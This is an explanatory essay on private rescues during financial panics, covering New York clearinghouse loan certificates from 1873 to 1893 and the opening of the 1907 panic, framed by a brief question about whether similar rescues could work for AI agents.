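# Private Coordinated Rescues in Financial Crises, and Whether They Could Work for AI Agents

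## What a financial panic is and who can stop one

In a private financial rescue, firms use their own money or credit to save another firm or a whole market. American bankers organised several between 1873 and 1907, when the United States had no central bank, and a group of banks and securities firms organised another in 1998 for Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund. Other attempts failed. AI agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks and act on other systems with little human direction. If many of them failed at once, could the companies behind them jointly contain the damage? The answer depends partly on what goes wrong in a financial panic, because bankers designed their methods for that problem and those methods may not suit a different one.

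In a bank run, depositors rush to take their money out of a particular bank. A panic is wider, and Tallman (2012), in *The Panic of 1907*, distinguishes the two by where the money goes. Depositors who flee one doubtful bank can move their money to a sounder one, so the banking system as a whole loses nothing. In a panic they keep the cash, so banks as a group have less of it and must cut their lending. Other banks can rescue a bank after a run by lending back the deposits it lost, but in a panic they are losing cash too.

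### A solvent bank that cannot pay

Banks borrow short and lend long. A depositor may ask for money back on any day, while a borrower who is building a factory needs years. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed in 1983 that this mismatch is what makes banks useful, as the Nobel Prize's *The laureates explained the central role of banks in financial crises* (2022) recounts: savers do not all need their money at the same time, so a bank can promise each of them instant access and still fund long projects. The promise holds only while most of them leave their money alone. Here is an invented bank, in millions of dollars:

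| What it has | | Where the money came from | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 20 | Deposits | 90 |
| Loans | 80 | Owners' equity | 10 |

The bank has assets of 100 and owes 90, so it is solvent. Its loans could lose 10 before depositors were at risk. But if a rumour makes all the depositors try to withdraw at once, the first in the queue take the 20 in cash, and the bank has to sell its loans to pay the other 70. A hurried buyer, who knows less about the borrowers than the bank does, might pay 80 cents on the dollar, which raises 64. The bank is now 6 short, and the people at the back of the queue lose money even though every borrower would have repaid in full.

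At first the bank was illiquid, meaning it was short of cash although its assets were worth more than its debts. The forced sale left it insolvent, owing more than its assets were worth.

*Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) puts the same mechanism into a small model. A bank has cash $C$, loans $L$ and deposits $D$. Each dollar of loans eventually returns $\theta$, but a share $\rho$ of the loans' value is lost if the bank closes and a receiver has to collect them. The bank can eventually pay everyone if $\theta \geq (D-C)/L$. It is safe from a run only if it could pay everyone even after a forced closure, which requires $\theta \geq (D-C)/((1-\rho)L)$. For the invented bank, with $\rho$ at 0.2, the two thresholds are 0.875 and about 1.09. If $\theta$ is between them, depositors may all stay or all run, and either choice is sensible if they expect the others to do the same.

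Other banks can shrink that gap. If they lend 90 cents against each dollar of the bank's loans, it can raise 72, which is more than the 70 it needs. The run ends with every depositor paid and the bank in debt to the other banks. A loan is enough to rescue an illiquid firm like this one, and if the borrowers repay, nobody loses anything. Now suppose the bank's loans are worth only 60. The bank has 80 in all and owes 90, and no amount of lending can make up the difference. An insolvent firm like this needs a gift or a very risky investment, or its depositors take the loss.

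Banks can also suspend payments, which means jointly refusing to pay out deposits in cash while carrying on other business. New York's banks did this on 24 September 1873 through their clearinghouse, the association in which they settled what they owed one another. A suspension stops withdrawals, so banks do not have to sell their loans quickly, but depositors who need the cash that week cannot get it. It also gives a bank time to have its books examined. In the model in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (2026), depositors run on a sound bank after seeing an overly pessimistic signal. The bank suspends, pays for an examination, and reopens once the examiners have certified it.

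### How one failure becomes many

A panic spreads most simply through unpaid debts. In *Lombard Street*, his 1873 book on the London money market, Walter Bagehot, the editor of *The Economist*, described a dealer who has borrowed £50,000. The dealer cannot repay until he has sold or pledged his securities, but his creditor will not hand them over until he is repaid. The dealer defaults, so the creditor cannot pay a third person, who cannot pay a fourth, "and so on without end."

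Falling prices hurt even firms that the failed firm owed nothing. In a fire sale, a firm that must raise cash sells assets quickly, which lowers their price and makes everyone who holds the same assets poorer. *Banking Panics of the Gilded Age*, by Richardson and Sablik, describes how this happened in the summer of 1893. Banks in the American interior, facing runs, withdrew the money they kept in New York. The New York banks sold assets to pay them, and prices fell so far that the solvency of the whole banking system came into doubt. In early August the New York banks protected themselves by slowing the flow of currency to the interior, and many banks there failed because they couldn't meet withdrawals.

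Call loans made this worse. A call loan is a loan to a stockbroker, secured on shares, that the lender can recall at any time. New York's banks treated these loans as almost as good as cash. That was true for a single bank on an ordinary day, because another lender would usually take the loan over. But in a crisis, as Tallman explains, the banks all recalled their loans at once, and there were no other lenders to take them over. Share prices were already falling, so selling the shares behind a loan might not recover the money.

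Suspicion can also spread a panic between banks that have no financial link. Bagehot thought the failure of one big London bank would discredit the rest because the public knew so little about how any of them was run.

### Why outsiders cannot tell the two apart

A lender in a panic would like to help illiquid banks and not insolvent ones, but it is very hard to tell them apart during a run. Depositors can see that others are withdrawing their money, but they can't inspect the bank's loans. Market prices are a poor guide because fire sales push them below what the assets would fetch in calmer times. A bank's own assurances don't reveal much either, because the managers of a bad bank would give the same ones. Humphrey, in *Lender of Last Resort*, quotes Bagehot's imagined sceptic as saying "of course they say they are all perfect now". An examiner can judge better, but examinations take days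 and a run may last only hours.

People can still disagree decades later about whether a failed bank was sound. The Bank of the United States, a private bank despite its name, failed in December 1930. Milton Friedman called it a "perfectly good bank" that a run had destroyed. Later scholars pointed to its heavy property lending in a falling market, loans to insiders and deceptive accounts, problems that examiners had known about well before it failed.

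The recent evidence favours the sceptics in most cases. Correia and colleagues find that creditors of failed banks in the historical American system recovered about 75% of what they were owed on average, and that recoveries were low even when a run came first. In their model, creditors of a solvent bank recover at least $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the share of its loans' value lost through closure. A solvent bank that paid out 75% must therefore have lost at least a quarter of its loans' value through closure alone, which is possible but a lot to assume as the usual case. Liberty Street Economics (2024), the research blog of the New York Fed, reports from the same team's work that a run can be rejected as a plausible cause of more than 80 percent of failures before federal deposit insurance.

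These figures cover only banks that failed, so they exclude sound banks that were saved by timely loans from their neighbours. Correia and colleagues list cooperation between banks, along with fresh equity and suspension, among the reasons why runs so seldom caused strong banks to fail. The evidence is therefore not an argument against private rescues, though it does suggest that a bank still heading for failure after its neighbours have examined it is probably insolvent.

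### Bagehot's rule

A lender of last resort is an institution that lends to sound but cash-short firms in a crisis when nobody else will. The usual summary of its duties is to lend freely, against good collateral, at a penalty rate. *Bagehot for Central Bankers* (Le Maux, 2021) calls this an adage associated with Bagehot's name.

Bagehot gave a reason for each part. The lender must lend freely because the whole market would hear within half an hour that someone with good security had been refused, and the news would spread the alarm that the lending was meant to calm. The rate must be very high from early on, to deter people who are borrowing only from nerves. Collateral protects the lender, and Bagehot wanted it judged by what was good security in ordinary times, which avoids the problem of fire-sale prices. This also solves part of the problem of telling sound firms from unsound ones, since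 the lender can judge the security instead of the whole firm. Humphrey sees the penalty rate as a further test, because a bank that could borrow more cheaply in the market would do so, and one that comes to the central bank anyway is probably in worse shape.

Firms with no good collateral should fail. Bagehot thought there were few of them and that refusing to lend to them would not deepen a panic. Letting them fail is meant to limit moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when others will bear part of the loss. The banker and economist Henry Thornton warned in 1802 that if the Bank of England relieved every rash country bank, it "might encourage their improvidence". The same objection applies to deposit insurance, which stops runs by guaranteeing deposits, because depositors no longer need to care what the bank does with their money.

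It is less clear how much moral hazard Bagehot's kind of lending creates. *Bagehot for beginners*, by Bignon, Flandreau and Ugolini, finds that the Bank of England moved gradually toward lending freely on good collateral after 1847, and was already doing so before *Lombard Street* appeared. The Bank's exposure to defaults fell as it made this change. This is reassuring about the lender's losses, but it is little evidence about rescues in which the collateral is bad.

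### What a private group lacks

In Bagehot's day, the Bank of England was a company with shareholders. Many people held that it owed the public nothing, and one of its directors, Thomson Hankey, attacked the idea that it should keep money ready for bankers who had tied up their own. Bagehot replied that it had to lend, because if it refused, the other banks would have to withdraw their deposits from it and it would fail along with them. He applied his rule to whoever held the final reserve, "whether one bank or many", so in principle a group of private banks could follow it.

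They would do so with one great handicap. When Overend and Gurney, a leading London finance house, collapsed in 1866, the Bank had about £5.8 million in its banking reserve. Within days it had lent £13 million of new money and the reserve was gone. An Act of 1844 limited the notes it could issue, but the government let it exceed the limit, as it had in 1847 and 1857. People accepted the Bank's notes as final payment, so the only real ceiling was a legal one, and ministers could lift it with a letter. Private banks have no such letter to wait for. They can move cash from the strong to the weak, but the total stays the same, and in a panic the total is what is shrinking. (American clearinghouses tried to get round this with loan certificates, a substitute for cash that only their own members would take.)

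A central bank, unlike a private firm, also has a duty to keep lending in a panic. Humphrey, drawing on Thornton, explains that an ordinary banker who cuts lending makes his own bank safer and does little harm to the financial system, but a central bank is so large that cutting its lending would deepen the panic. Bagehot's argument that the lender must lend to save itself therefore weakens as the lender gets smaller. A mid-sized bank might do best to free-ride, hoarding cash while others pay for the rescue.

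### The United States without a central bank

The federal charter of the Second Bank of the United States expired in 1836, after President Andrew Jackson had vetoed its renewal. Congress did not create the Federal Reserve until 1913, and its banks opened in 1914. Hill writes in *The Second Bank of the United States* that the Second Bank had never served as a lender of last resort or held other banks' reserves. So in 1836 the country perhaps lost an institution that might have become a rescuer, as the Bank of England did, rather than one that already was.

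That left the money that could stop a panic in three places. The Treasury had gold and, in good years, a budget surplus that it could deposit with banks, but its means were small. In 1907, by Tallman's account, it supplied a little over $40 million and had effectively nothing left by 25 October. Private banks held their own reserves, but these were scattered among mostly single-office banks. Much of this money was also less secure than it looked, because a country bank could count its deposit at a New York bank towards its legal reserve, while the New York bank used such deposits largely to fund call loans. The rest was abroad, with lenders such as the Bank of England and the Rothschilds, who had their own needs. After losing gold to America in 1906, the Bank of England restricted the short-term bills that Americans used to borrow in London, and the restriction was still causing harm in the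 autumn of 1907. No standing arrangement joined the three sources, so J. P. Morgan, the New York banker who came nearest to joining them, had to negotiate afresh each time.

Under that system, bankers had to find the cash for a rescue themselves, with whatever the Treasury could spare, or else invent a substitute for cash or suspend payments. The creation of the Federal Reserve changed the role of private money, but how much depended on what the central bank chose to do. In 1998, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought Long-Term Capital Management's creditors together but lent the fund nothing, so the creditors supplied all the money and took all the risk. In 2023, the Federal Reserve lent to First Republic, a California bank, while eleven large banks placed deposits there. A bank that can already borrow from the central bank against good collateral mainly needs its peers to risk money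 on its being solvent, a risk Bagehot told the lender of last resort not to take.

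## Clearinghouse loan certificates in the panics of 1873 to 1893

In a panic, a New York bank needed cash both for depositors withdrawing notes and coin and for the city's other banks, which it had to pay every business day for the cheques its customers had written. The banks had little control over what depositors would accept, but they could decide what to accept from one another. From 1860 onwards, they sometimes accepted loan certificates, which a clearinghouse member could borrow against collateral and use instead of cash to pay other members. This left the borrowing bank with more cash for its depositors.

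### Netting

Suppose that customers of Bank A write cheques for $100 to customers of Bank B, and customers of Bank B write cheques for $300 to customers of Bank A. Without a clearinghouse, one porter carries $100 across town and another carries $300 back. With a clearinghouse, the banks net the two amounts, and B pays A $200. Hoag (2016) uses these figures in *Clearinghouse loan certificates as interbank loans in the United States, 1860–1913* to show what netting saves.

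The New York Clearing House did this for about sixty banks at once. Each morning, clerks went from desk to desk handing over the cheques drawn on each bank. *How Did Pre-Fed Banking Panics End?* (Gorton and Tallman, 2016) quotes an 1888 account in which the exchange took about ten minutes. Each bank then owed or was due a single sum, and settlement was over by three o'clock. The balances came to only 2 to 5% of the value of the cheques, according to a figure from the New York banker James Cannon cited in *Clearing House Currency* (Timberlake, 2014).

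Netting also exposed the banks to one another. A bank could fail between the morning exchange and the afternoon settlement, and the loss might fall on a bank that had never taken one of its cheques. The members therefore screened newcomers and inspected any bank they doubted. They were not always candid with the public about what they found. In November 1881, amid rumours about the Tradesmen's National Bank, the clearinghouse's committee examined it and told the newspapers that it was "entirely sound". Five days later, according to its minutes, the committee disapproved of the bank's weak assets and large loans to its own officers, and warned the officers that disaster would follow unless they reformed.

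In a panic, the daily settlement discouraged lending. When a bank makes a loan, the borrower spends it by cheque, the recipients deposit the cheques at other banks, and the next day the lending bank owes those banks cash. Most of these debts cancel if all the banks lend at the same pace, but a bank that lends while the rest hoard loses cash to them. Few banks were willing to do this in 1893, even though certificates were available that year. By Hoag's figures, 11 of the 64 members increased their loans between December 1892 and the early autumn of 1893, by an average of 6.7%, while the other 53 cut theirs by an average of 13.2%.

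### The life of a loan certificate

The members first had to vote that the crisis was bad enough to justify issuing certificates. They then appointed a Loan Committee of bank officers, usually five. Banks that wanted certificates brought the committee collateral, mostly commercial paper (business customers' promises to pay), with the rest mainly stocks and bonds. *Close but not a Central Bank* (Moen and Tallman, 2013) gives the usual limit on certificates as 75% of the collateral's value, though the committee could go higher or lower. The committee accepted United States government bonds at face value. It based the value of other securities on market prices, so when share prices fell in a panic, the same shares supported fewer certificates. This was stricter than Bagehot's advice to judge collateral by what was good security in ordinary times.

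Each certificate carried the borrowing bank's name. At the afternoon settlement, the borrowing bank handed over the certificate instead of cash, and the clearinghouse's manager passed it to a bank that was due money. That bank had to accept it, and the clearinghouse once suspended the Chemical National Bank's membership for three months for refusing.

In return the holder earned interest from the borrower, at 7% a year in 1873 and 6% in the later panics. The holder could also use the certificate to settle its own debts at the clearinghouse, and the interest then went to the next holder. To get its collateral back, the borrower had to recover the certificates that carried its name. Holders were reluctant to give up 6% once market rates had fallen, so a borrower would announce a date on which its certificates would stop earning interest. Hoag thinks that the holders then sent them through the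 clearing like cheques, but the records are inconclusive.

If a borrower failed and its collateral fell short, the surviving members shared the loss in proportion to their capital and surplus (the owners' money in each bank).

Suppose a bank deposits $100,000 of collateral and receives $75,000 of certificates. It uses $60,000 to pay other members and keeps the remaining $15,000. It pays 6% annual interest on the $60,000, or $300 a month, to the banks that hold those certificates. It pays no net interest on the $15,000 because it would be paying itself. Then the bank fails, and the Loan Committee sells the collateral in a bad market for $45,000, leaving the holders $15,000 short. If the bank's other assets yield nothing, the surviving members cover the shortfall in proportion to their capital, so a member with a tenth of that capital pays $1,500.

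It pays this whether or not it ever held one of the certificates. Without the sharing rule, a bank holding all $60,000 would have lost $15,000 on a loan it had no right to refuse, so the rule made compulsory acceptance more tolerable. The collateral also protected the members. In this example, it would have to lose more than 40% of its value before any of them paid anything.

The clearinghouse had no capital of its own, so if a loss exceeded the collateral, it could cover the rest only by asking its members for money afterwards. A modern clearinghouse makes its members pay into a default fund beforehand.

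Compulsory acceptance also prevented one kind of free riding, because a strong member could not protect its own cash by insisting that a weak one pay in cash. But the rule bound only members, and it did not require them to keep lending to customers. Certificates were also less useful to a bank than cash. New York's banks faced a $100 fine each time they paid certificates out to depositors, and the certificates probably did not count towards legally required reserves.

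### Four panics

New York's banks used loan certificates in each of the four panics from 1873 to 1893. The amounts below, in millions of dollars, come from Moen and Tallman, who used the Loan Committees' minutes and published balance sheets.

| | 1873 | 1884 | 1890 | 1893 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates issued | 25.8 | 24.9 | 16.6 | 41.5 |
| Most outstanding at once | 23.2 | 21.9 | 15.5 | 38.3 |
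| The same, as a share of cash reserves | 64% | 32% | 20% | 40% |
| Members that borrowed | 32 of 60 (53%) | 20 of 65 (31%) | 24 of 66 (36%) | 38 of 70 (54%) |
| Pooled reserves | Yes | No | No | No |
| Suspension | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The panic of 1873 began on 18 September with the failure of Jay Cooke and Company, a respected merchant bank that had put too much money into railroad bonds. On 20 September the stock exchange closed for ten days, and the clearinghouse authorised $10 million of loan certificates, the first of three instalments of that size. The same day, its members took the much bolder step of pooling their cash. Their resolution made the legal-tender money of all the banks "a common fund, held for mutual aid and protection", which a committee could move from one bank to another. A bank that declined to take full part faced expulsion.

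Even so, the banks partially suspended payments four days later. They kept sending currency to banks in the interior, but local depositors could no longer count on getting cash. The pool lasted until 1 November. Gorton and Tallman find the same sixty banks on the membership lists from before the panic and from June 1874. But another list they cite records one member, the National Bank of the Commonwealth, as being in receivership on 22 September. Its creditors apparently lost nothing.

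### Why the banks gave up pooling

New York's banks never pooled their reserves again, although O. M. W. Sprague, who wrote the standard early history of these crises, credited the pool and the certificates together with easing the panic. The pool could supply cash to a bank that needed it, whereas certificates only spared a bank from paying cash out. Pooling also made banks less likely to work against one another to protect their own reserves.

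Sprague gave two reasons why the members dropped the cash pool. Some banks had accepted special deposits that the pool did not cover, so the sharing was unequal. The careful banks also felt that they were subsidising reckless competitors, which could run down their own cash in good times and draw on other banks' cash in bad ones. This is a form of moral hazard. Moen and Tallman add that a bank earned nothing on the cash it supplied to the pool, while a bank that accepted a certificate earned 6 or 7%.

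It is hard to tell how much the banks lost by not pooling their reserves in 1893. Sprague blamed that year's suspension on the uneven way withdrawals had hit the banks, a problem that a pool would have reduced. But the pool of 1873 did not prevent a suspension either. Comparing the two panics is not a fair test of pooling, because the banks entered the earlier one much weaker, with cash reserves of 15% of net deposits, compared with 22% in 1893.

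### 1884: carrying one bank

The trouble in May 1884 was mostly confined to a few banks. Marine National Bank closed on the 6th, after the failure of a brokerage house closely tied to it. The clearinghouse examined the bank, found evidence of misconduct and too few good assets, and publicly refused to help. A week later, news broke that the president of Second National Bank had misappropriated more than $3 million. On the 14th, Metropolitan National Bank, the subject of rumours about speculation in railroad shares, could not pay the $575,000 it owed at the clearinghouse and closed.

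Metropolitan's failure would have been much more dangerous than Marine's because about two-thirds of its deposits belonged to other banks. Examiners inspected Metropolitan the same day and judged it solvent, the members voted unanimously to issue certificates, and the bank reopened on the 15th. It then borrowed about $7.5 million in certificates, a third of all those issued in the panic and more than three times its own cash reserves.

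The run on Metropolitan continued anyway, and its net deposits fell from $7.4 million on 17 May to $1.7 million two weeks later. But the other banks kept paying depositors in cash, and the panic barely spread beyond New York. The Yale New Bagehot Project's *United States*, a case study of the 1884 lending, attributes this largely to how quickly the clearinghouse acted, when only three of its members had suffered runs. The Comptroller of the Currency, the federal official who supervised national banks, thought the same at the time.

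Metropolitan went into voluntary liquidation in November with more than $5 million of certificates still unredeemed. At least a quarter of its collateral was a single block of railroad bonds that would have been hard to sell, and the Loan Committee held them until at least September 1885 in the hope of a better price. The clearinghouse agreed to lower the interest on the certificates, and the last of them were not cancelled until 23 September 1886, more than two years after the panic.

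The examiners thought Metropolitan was sound, and there is no record of a loss on the certificates. But repayment took 28 months and required a cut in interest, so the bank's soundness is less clear than the examiners judged. The loan certainly gave the members time. Metropolitan closed months after the danger to other banks had passed, and Gorton and Tallman regard this delay as essential to the clearinghouse's strategy.

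The episode also made the clearinghouse stricter. In June 1884 it gave its committee explicit power to examine any member at any time and to demand securities from it. Because the banks had to guarantee one another's debts, they wanted a say in how those debts arose. In a resolution that month, the committee wrote that in a serious crisis each member "is involuntarily compelled to make common cause with every other member".

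### 1890: certificates after the Treasury's money

In 1890 the Treasury provided most of the relief, before the clearinghouse acted. Money was tight in New York in August and September, when cash flowed out to the farm states to pay for moving the crops. Between 19 July and 1 November the Treasury spent $99 million redeeming government bonds, about six times the value of the certificates that the clearinghouse issued later. That used up most of its surplus, so it had little left in November, when the near-collapse of the London merchant bank Barings caused new trouble.

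On 11 November a New York brokerage house, Decker, Howell and Company, failed. It owed money to the Bank of North America, which was left $900,000 short at the clearinghouse. J. P. Morgan gathered the heads of nine banks, and each bank lent $100,000 against securities. The clearinghouse authorised loan certificates the same day. On the 12th the Bank of North America borrowed $900,000 in certificates and repaid the nine banks. Within about a day, the risk had passed from nine volunteer banks to all the clearinghouse's members, which had no choice about bearing it.

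Two other banks had lent $60,000 to the North River Bank in the same way, and it too repaid them by borrowing certificates. State examiners closed North River as insolvent that day. Nobody had examined it before it borrowed, although the clearinghouse had examined Metropolitan before it borrowed in 1884. North River was the only clearinghouse member to fail in the panic, and the banks did not suspend cash payments.

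Moen and Tallman think the certificates' success in 1890 relied heavily on the Treasury's earlier spending. The Comptroller thought lack of confidence had done more damage than lack of cash, in which case the amounts are a poor guide to how much the certificates helped. The Yale New Bagehot Project's *United States* case study of 1890 treats August to September and November as separate episodes, with the Treasury relieving the first and the clearinghouse the second. That seems right but incomplete, because the banks would have met the November shock with less cash if the Treasury had not spent so freely beforehand. The 1890 panic is therefore weak evidence of what a private group can do alone.

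### 1893: certificates were not enough

The clearinghouse acted even earlier in 1893. The panic started in the interior, and the members authorised certificates on 15 June, when New York's banks were not yet in general trouble. They issued more than in any of the previous panics. Some banks were under strain, and Mercantile National borrowed more than its entire capital and surplus. New York's bankers complained that Chicago's clearinghouse, which had agreed to nothing by late July, was leaving them to fight the panic without it. The Chicago clearinghouse issued no certificates that year.

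Interior banks kept withdrawing cash, and about 3 August 1893 the New York banks suspended cash payments. No member of the New York Clearing House failed, but the historian Elmus Wicker counts 503 bank failures across the country, compared with 18 in 1890. Certificates protected the members who could borrow them, but they gave country banks no cash to meet a run.

The suspension brought in new cash from abroad, which the certificates could not do. When banks stopped paying out cash freely, people who needed it began buying it with cheques at a premium. By 8 August, $1.00 in currency cost between $1.04 and $1.05 in cheques. This made it profitable to import gold. The gold in a British pound was worth about $4.87 at the official rate, but with cash at a 4% premium it bought about $5.06 in cheques. A New York bank could therefore pay $4.90 for a pound, a price at which gold would normally have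 been flowing out of the country, and still make about 3%, before shipping costs, on a voyage of a few weeks.

About $40 million of gold reached the United States in August. By the end of the month the premium on cash was below 1%, and in early September the New York banks resumed normal payments. The banks could not create cash, but they had made it expensive enough that foreigners sent some. This left depositors to go without cash for a month or pay the premium.

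### How depositors came to trust the banks again

Gorton and Tallman use this premium to study why panics ended. They argue that the clearinghouse shifted depositors' concern from the soundness of their own bank to that of the banks as a group, partly by withholding information. In normal times, each member had to publish its main figures every week. In all five panics from 1873 to 1907, the clearinghouse stopped publishing figures for each bank and released only the totals. It withheld the individual figures for one week in 1884 and more than two months in 1873. In the severe panics, it also kept secret which banks had borrowed certificates. Depositors therefore could not identify the weakest bank and run on it, which would have led to a run on the next weakest.

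The clearinghouse did release the verdicts of its special examinations, but no other details. Gorton and Tallman count thirteen such examinations in the five panics, including five of non-member banks. A favourable verdict was supposed to end rumours about a bank, while an unfavourable one could put it out of business. In May 1893, the committee spent two hours going through the National Bank of Deposit's assets and recommended that it close.

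Gorton and Tallman also argue that issuing the certificates bound the banks into a single institution, because all the members were jointly liable for them. During a suspension, banks also gave customers certified cheques stamped "Payable through the Clearing House". The holder could deposit one at another member bank but could not demand cash for it. The premium on cash was the discount on these cheques, and Gorton and Tallman read it as a measure of the fear that the whole group might fail.

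The currency premium reached about 5% in each of the three panics with a suspension, in 1873, 1893 and 1907. Each time, it fell to zero before the banks resumed cash payments, and they published their individual figures only later. The premium also tended to fall in weeks when the banks' cash reserves rose. This relationship is statistically distinguishable from zero in 1893 and 1907 but not in 1873, and there are only 22 weekly observations across the three panics. For 1907, Gorton and Tallman also report a correlation of −0.89 between the premium and the gold imported up to that point. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because accumulated imports can only rise, so almost anything that declined over those two months would correlate strongly with them.

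The premium is also an imperfect measure of fear. Gorton and Tallman calculate from it that the implied probability of a general default was 80% at the start. But they accept that cash is also convenient, and people who need it for wages or small purchases will pay extra for it even if they are confident that every bank will eventually pay. The 80% is therefore best taken as an upper limit. The order of events is stronger evidence, since the premium disappeared before the banks were willing to hand out cash freely.

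The record on losses is very good. Gorton and Tallman's final tally is five failures among New York members in the five panics: two in 1884, one in 1890, two in 1907, and none in 1873 or 1893. The tally excludes Metropolitan, which liquidated voluntarily, and evidently the Bank of the Commonwealth. According to a 1904 history they quote, the clearinghouse had issued nearly $169 million of certificates since 1860, all redeemed "without the loss of a dollar". In 1908 its president, Alexander Gilbert, made the same claim for $260 million. Gilbert had a strong interest in making that claim, but nothing in Hoag's search of the minutes contradicts it. One would also expect low losses from a lender that took at least 25% extra collateral on most securities and could turn away a bank like Marine. The low losses show that members could lend to one another safely, but not that they lent enough to stop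 a panic.

### A central bank, or banks lending to each other?

Timberlake, an economist who wants private institutions to replace the Federal Reserve, calls the clearinghouse a "private, market-directed central bank". He says it became a lender itself by issuing certificates worth more than the money it held. Gary Gorton and Donald Mullineaux had already stressed in 1987 that clearinghouses also examined and monitored their members, much as a public supervisor does.

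Hoag objects that the clearinghouse had nothing to lend. When Bank B pays Bank A with a $200 certificate, Bank A goes without $200 in cash it would have received that afternoon, and it gets all the interest. In substance, A has lent B $200, and the clearinghouse has arranged the loan. Many banks both borrowed and lent this way. In 1884 and 1893, about a quarter of the banks that borrowed certificates were net lenders, because they held more of other banks' certificates than they had issued themselves. Timberlake's own description is similar to Hoag's. He writes that the loan committee would find a bank with plentiful reserves to lend to the needy one, and compares this with today's market in overnight loans between banks.

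Hoag also doubts that the members became a single bank. The members guaranteed only the certificates, which amounted to 3 to 7% of the New York national banks' assets in these panics, by Moen and Tallman's figures. A depositor in a failed bank therefore had no claim on the other members for most of what he was owed. Gorton and Tallman acknowledge that even the certified cheques carried no explicit guarantee.

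Hoag uses Metropolitan's failure to test whether the clearinghouse stood between borrower and lender, as a modern futures clearinghouse does. If it did, it should have paid off the holders of Metropolitan's certificates promptly and kept up their interest in the meantime. At 6%, the interest on $5 million was $300,000 a year, more than the clearinghouse spent in total, so it would have had to ask the members for the money. Hoag finds no such request in the minutes for 1884 to 1887. He concludes that the members guaranteed only that holders would be paid eventually. He admits that this is an argument from silence, but it would be strange to leave a levy of that size out of the minutes.

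The arrangement also differed from ordinary lending in three ways that made it a rescue. A bank could not refuse to lend to a competitor, though in a panic it usually would have refused an ordinary loan. The rate was fixed in advance, and all the banks shared the loss.

Moen and Tallman ask whether the banks also acted together in deciding to borrow. According to the minutes, no more than 55% of members borrowed in any of the four panics. The National Bank of Commerce, one of the two largest in 1873, took no certificates that year, and four of the six largest banks took none in 1884. These figures contradict Cannon, who sat on the Loan Committee of 1907 and wrote afterwards that until that year it had been the "almost universal rule" for all members to take certificates whenever any of them needed to. In his account, this let strong banks hide the weak ones and freed up more cash for the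 market. Four of the six largest also took none in 1890, although the *New York Times* reported that year that some of the larger banks had a tacit understanding to apply for certificates they did not need, to remove the stigma.

Moen and Tallman suspect that banks borrowed when they themselves were short of cash and gave little thought to the system as a whole. This mattered, they point out, because the clearinghouse could issue certificates only if a bank asked for them, and it could not make a bank ask. A central bank, by contrast, can buy securities to add money to the market when it thinks more is needed.

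Their evidence on banks' motives is weaker than their numbers. A bank that borrowed nothing still contributed as a lender, because it accepted other banks' certificates and guaranteed them with its capital. And in 1873 and 1893 the six largest banks together took a share of the certificates close to their share of members' assets or capital, which is roughly what a coordinated plan would have produced. Ellis Tallman co-wrote both this paper and the one with Gorton, and the two are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Members shared the risk but let each bank decide how much help to request, and in the severe panics the banks requested too little to prevent a suspension.

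### Doubtful legality

Congress had imposed a 10% tax on state bank notes, which drove them out of use. If loan certificates were a kind of money, the banks owed this tax on them and never paid it. Defenders usually argued that the certificates never left the clearinghouse. The Comptroller called them mere "due bills", or acknowledgements of debt, and in 1895 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court, in *Philler v. Patterson*, found nothing illegal in the similar certificates of Philadelphia's banks.

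The National Bank Act of 1864 recognised "clearing-house certificates" as lawful money. The Act described certificates that represented coin or lawful money deposited at the clearinghouse. Members used these certificates for ordinary settlements to avoid carrying cash. Cannon thought the phrase also covered loan certificates, but those represented only securities. Hoag distinguishes the two kinds of certificate for this reason.

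From 1893 the defence no longer covered all certificates, because some clearinghouses, mainly in smaller southern cities, issued them in small denominations that people spent in shops. The practice eventually reached places such as Willacoochee, Georgia, which had a clearinghouse but only one bank. Barton Hepburn, a former Comptroller, thought that all the substitutes for cash in 1893 were illegal except the large certificates that banks used among themselves. But he thought the government had "wisely forbore to prosecute", because the notes had got crops to market and kept businesses running, and nobody had lost money on them. The authorities also generally tolerated suspension, which was illegal too.

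Timberlake concludes that the law was at fault. He would have let banks issue such currency openly, set up branches and decide how much cash to hold, since a reserve that the law forbids a bank to touch is little use in a panic. Congress did none of this before 1907. A banker who signed a small-denomination certificate in a panic was relying on officials not to enforce the law, either during the panic or afterward.

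## The panic of 1907

The firms that New York's clearinghouse could not help were mostly country banks in 1893, but by 1907 they included trust companies, some of which were among the largest deposit-takers in the city. Trusts were more lightly regulated than banks. They paid higher interest, kept less cash, and could buy property and shares, which national banks could not. In August 1907 they held $693 million in deposits, nearly a third of the city's total.

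The clearinghouse had offered the trusts membership in 1903 if they would hold cash worth 10% of their deposits, less than half of what national banks had to hold. But trust depositors wrote few cheques, as Tallman explains, and the trusts decided that cheaper cheque clearing was not worth the cost of the idle cash. They were probably right about the cheques, but by declining membership they also gave up access to loan certificates in a panic.

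### The copper corner

In mid-October F. Augustus Heinze, who controlled the Mercantile National Bank, tried to corner the shares of United Copper. In a corner, a speculator buys so many shares that anyone who has sold borrowed shares must buy replacements from him at the price he sets. The attempt collapsed on 15 and 16 October, and a brokerage failed. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money from Mercantile, and then from banks connected with Heinze's associate Charles Morse.

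These banks and their affiliates held $71 million of deposits, $56 million of it in five clearinghouse members. The clearinghouse lent to the members, but it made Heinze and Morse give up all their banking interests in the city and installed new managers. Its early statements were hesitant, and one representative said that the clearinghouse would not pay off Mercantile's depositors and that its help was temporary. On Monday 21 October, after its examiners had finished, it announced that the banks were solvent, and the runs on them soon stopped.

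Depositors could not have told from the published figures whether the suspect banks were likely to fail. *How J. P. Morgan Picked the Winners and Losers in the Panic* (Moen and Rodgers, 2022) compares the balance sheets of five Heinze and Morse banks with those of seven similar-sized members. The suspect banks had a little less cash (13% of assets against 15%) but more of their owners' money (23% against 17%).

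### Knickerbocker and Trust Company of America

Knickerbocker Trust was the city's third-largest trust company, with nearly $49 million in deposits. Its president, Charles Barney, had invested alongside Morse, and on Friday 18 October depositors began a run on the trust.

Knickerbocker cleared its cheques through a clearinghouse member, the National Bank of Commerce, which lent it money to cover withdrawals and then asked the clearinghouse for a loan on its behalf. The clearinghouse refused because it was keeping its resources for members. The bank then had to decide how much more of its own money to risk, knowing that if Knickerbocker closed, it would have no priority over ordinary depositors for repayment. On 21 October it announced that it would stop clearing for Knickerbocker. Depositors could infer that a bank familiar with the trust's affairs no longer wanted to deal with it. They withdrew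 $8 million the next day, and Knickerbocker closed.

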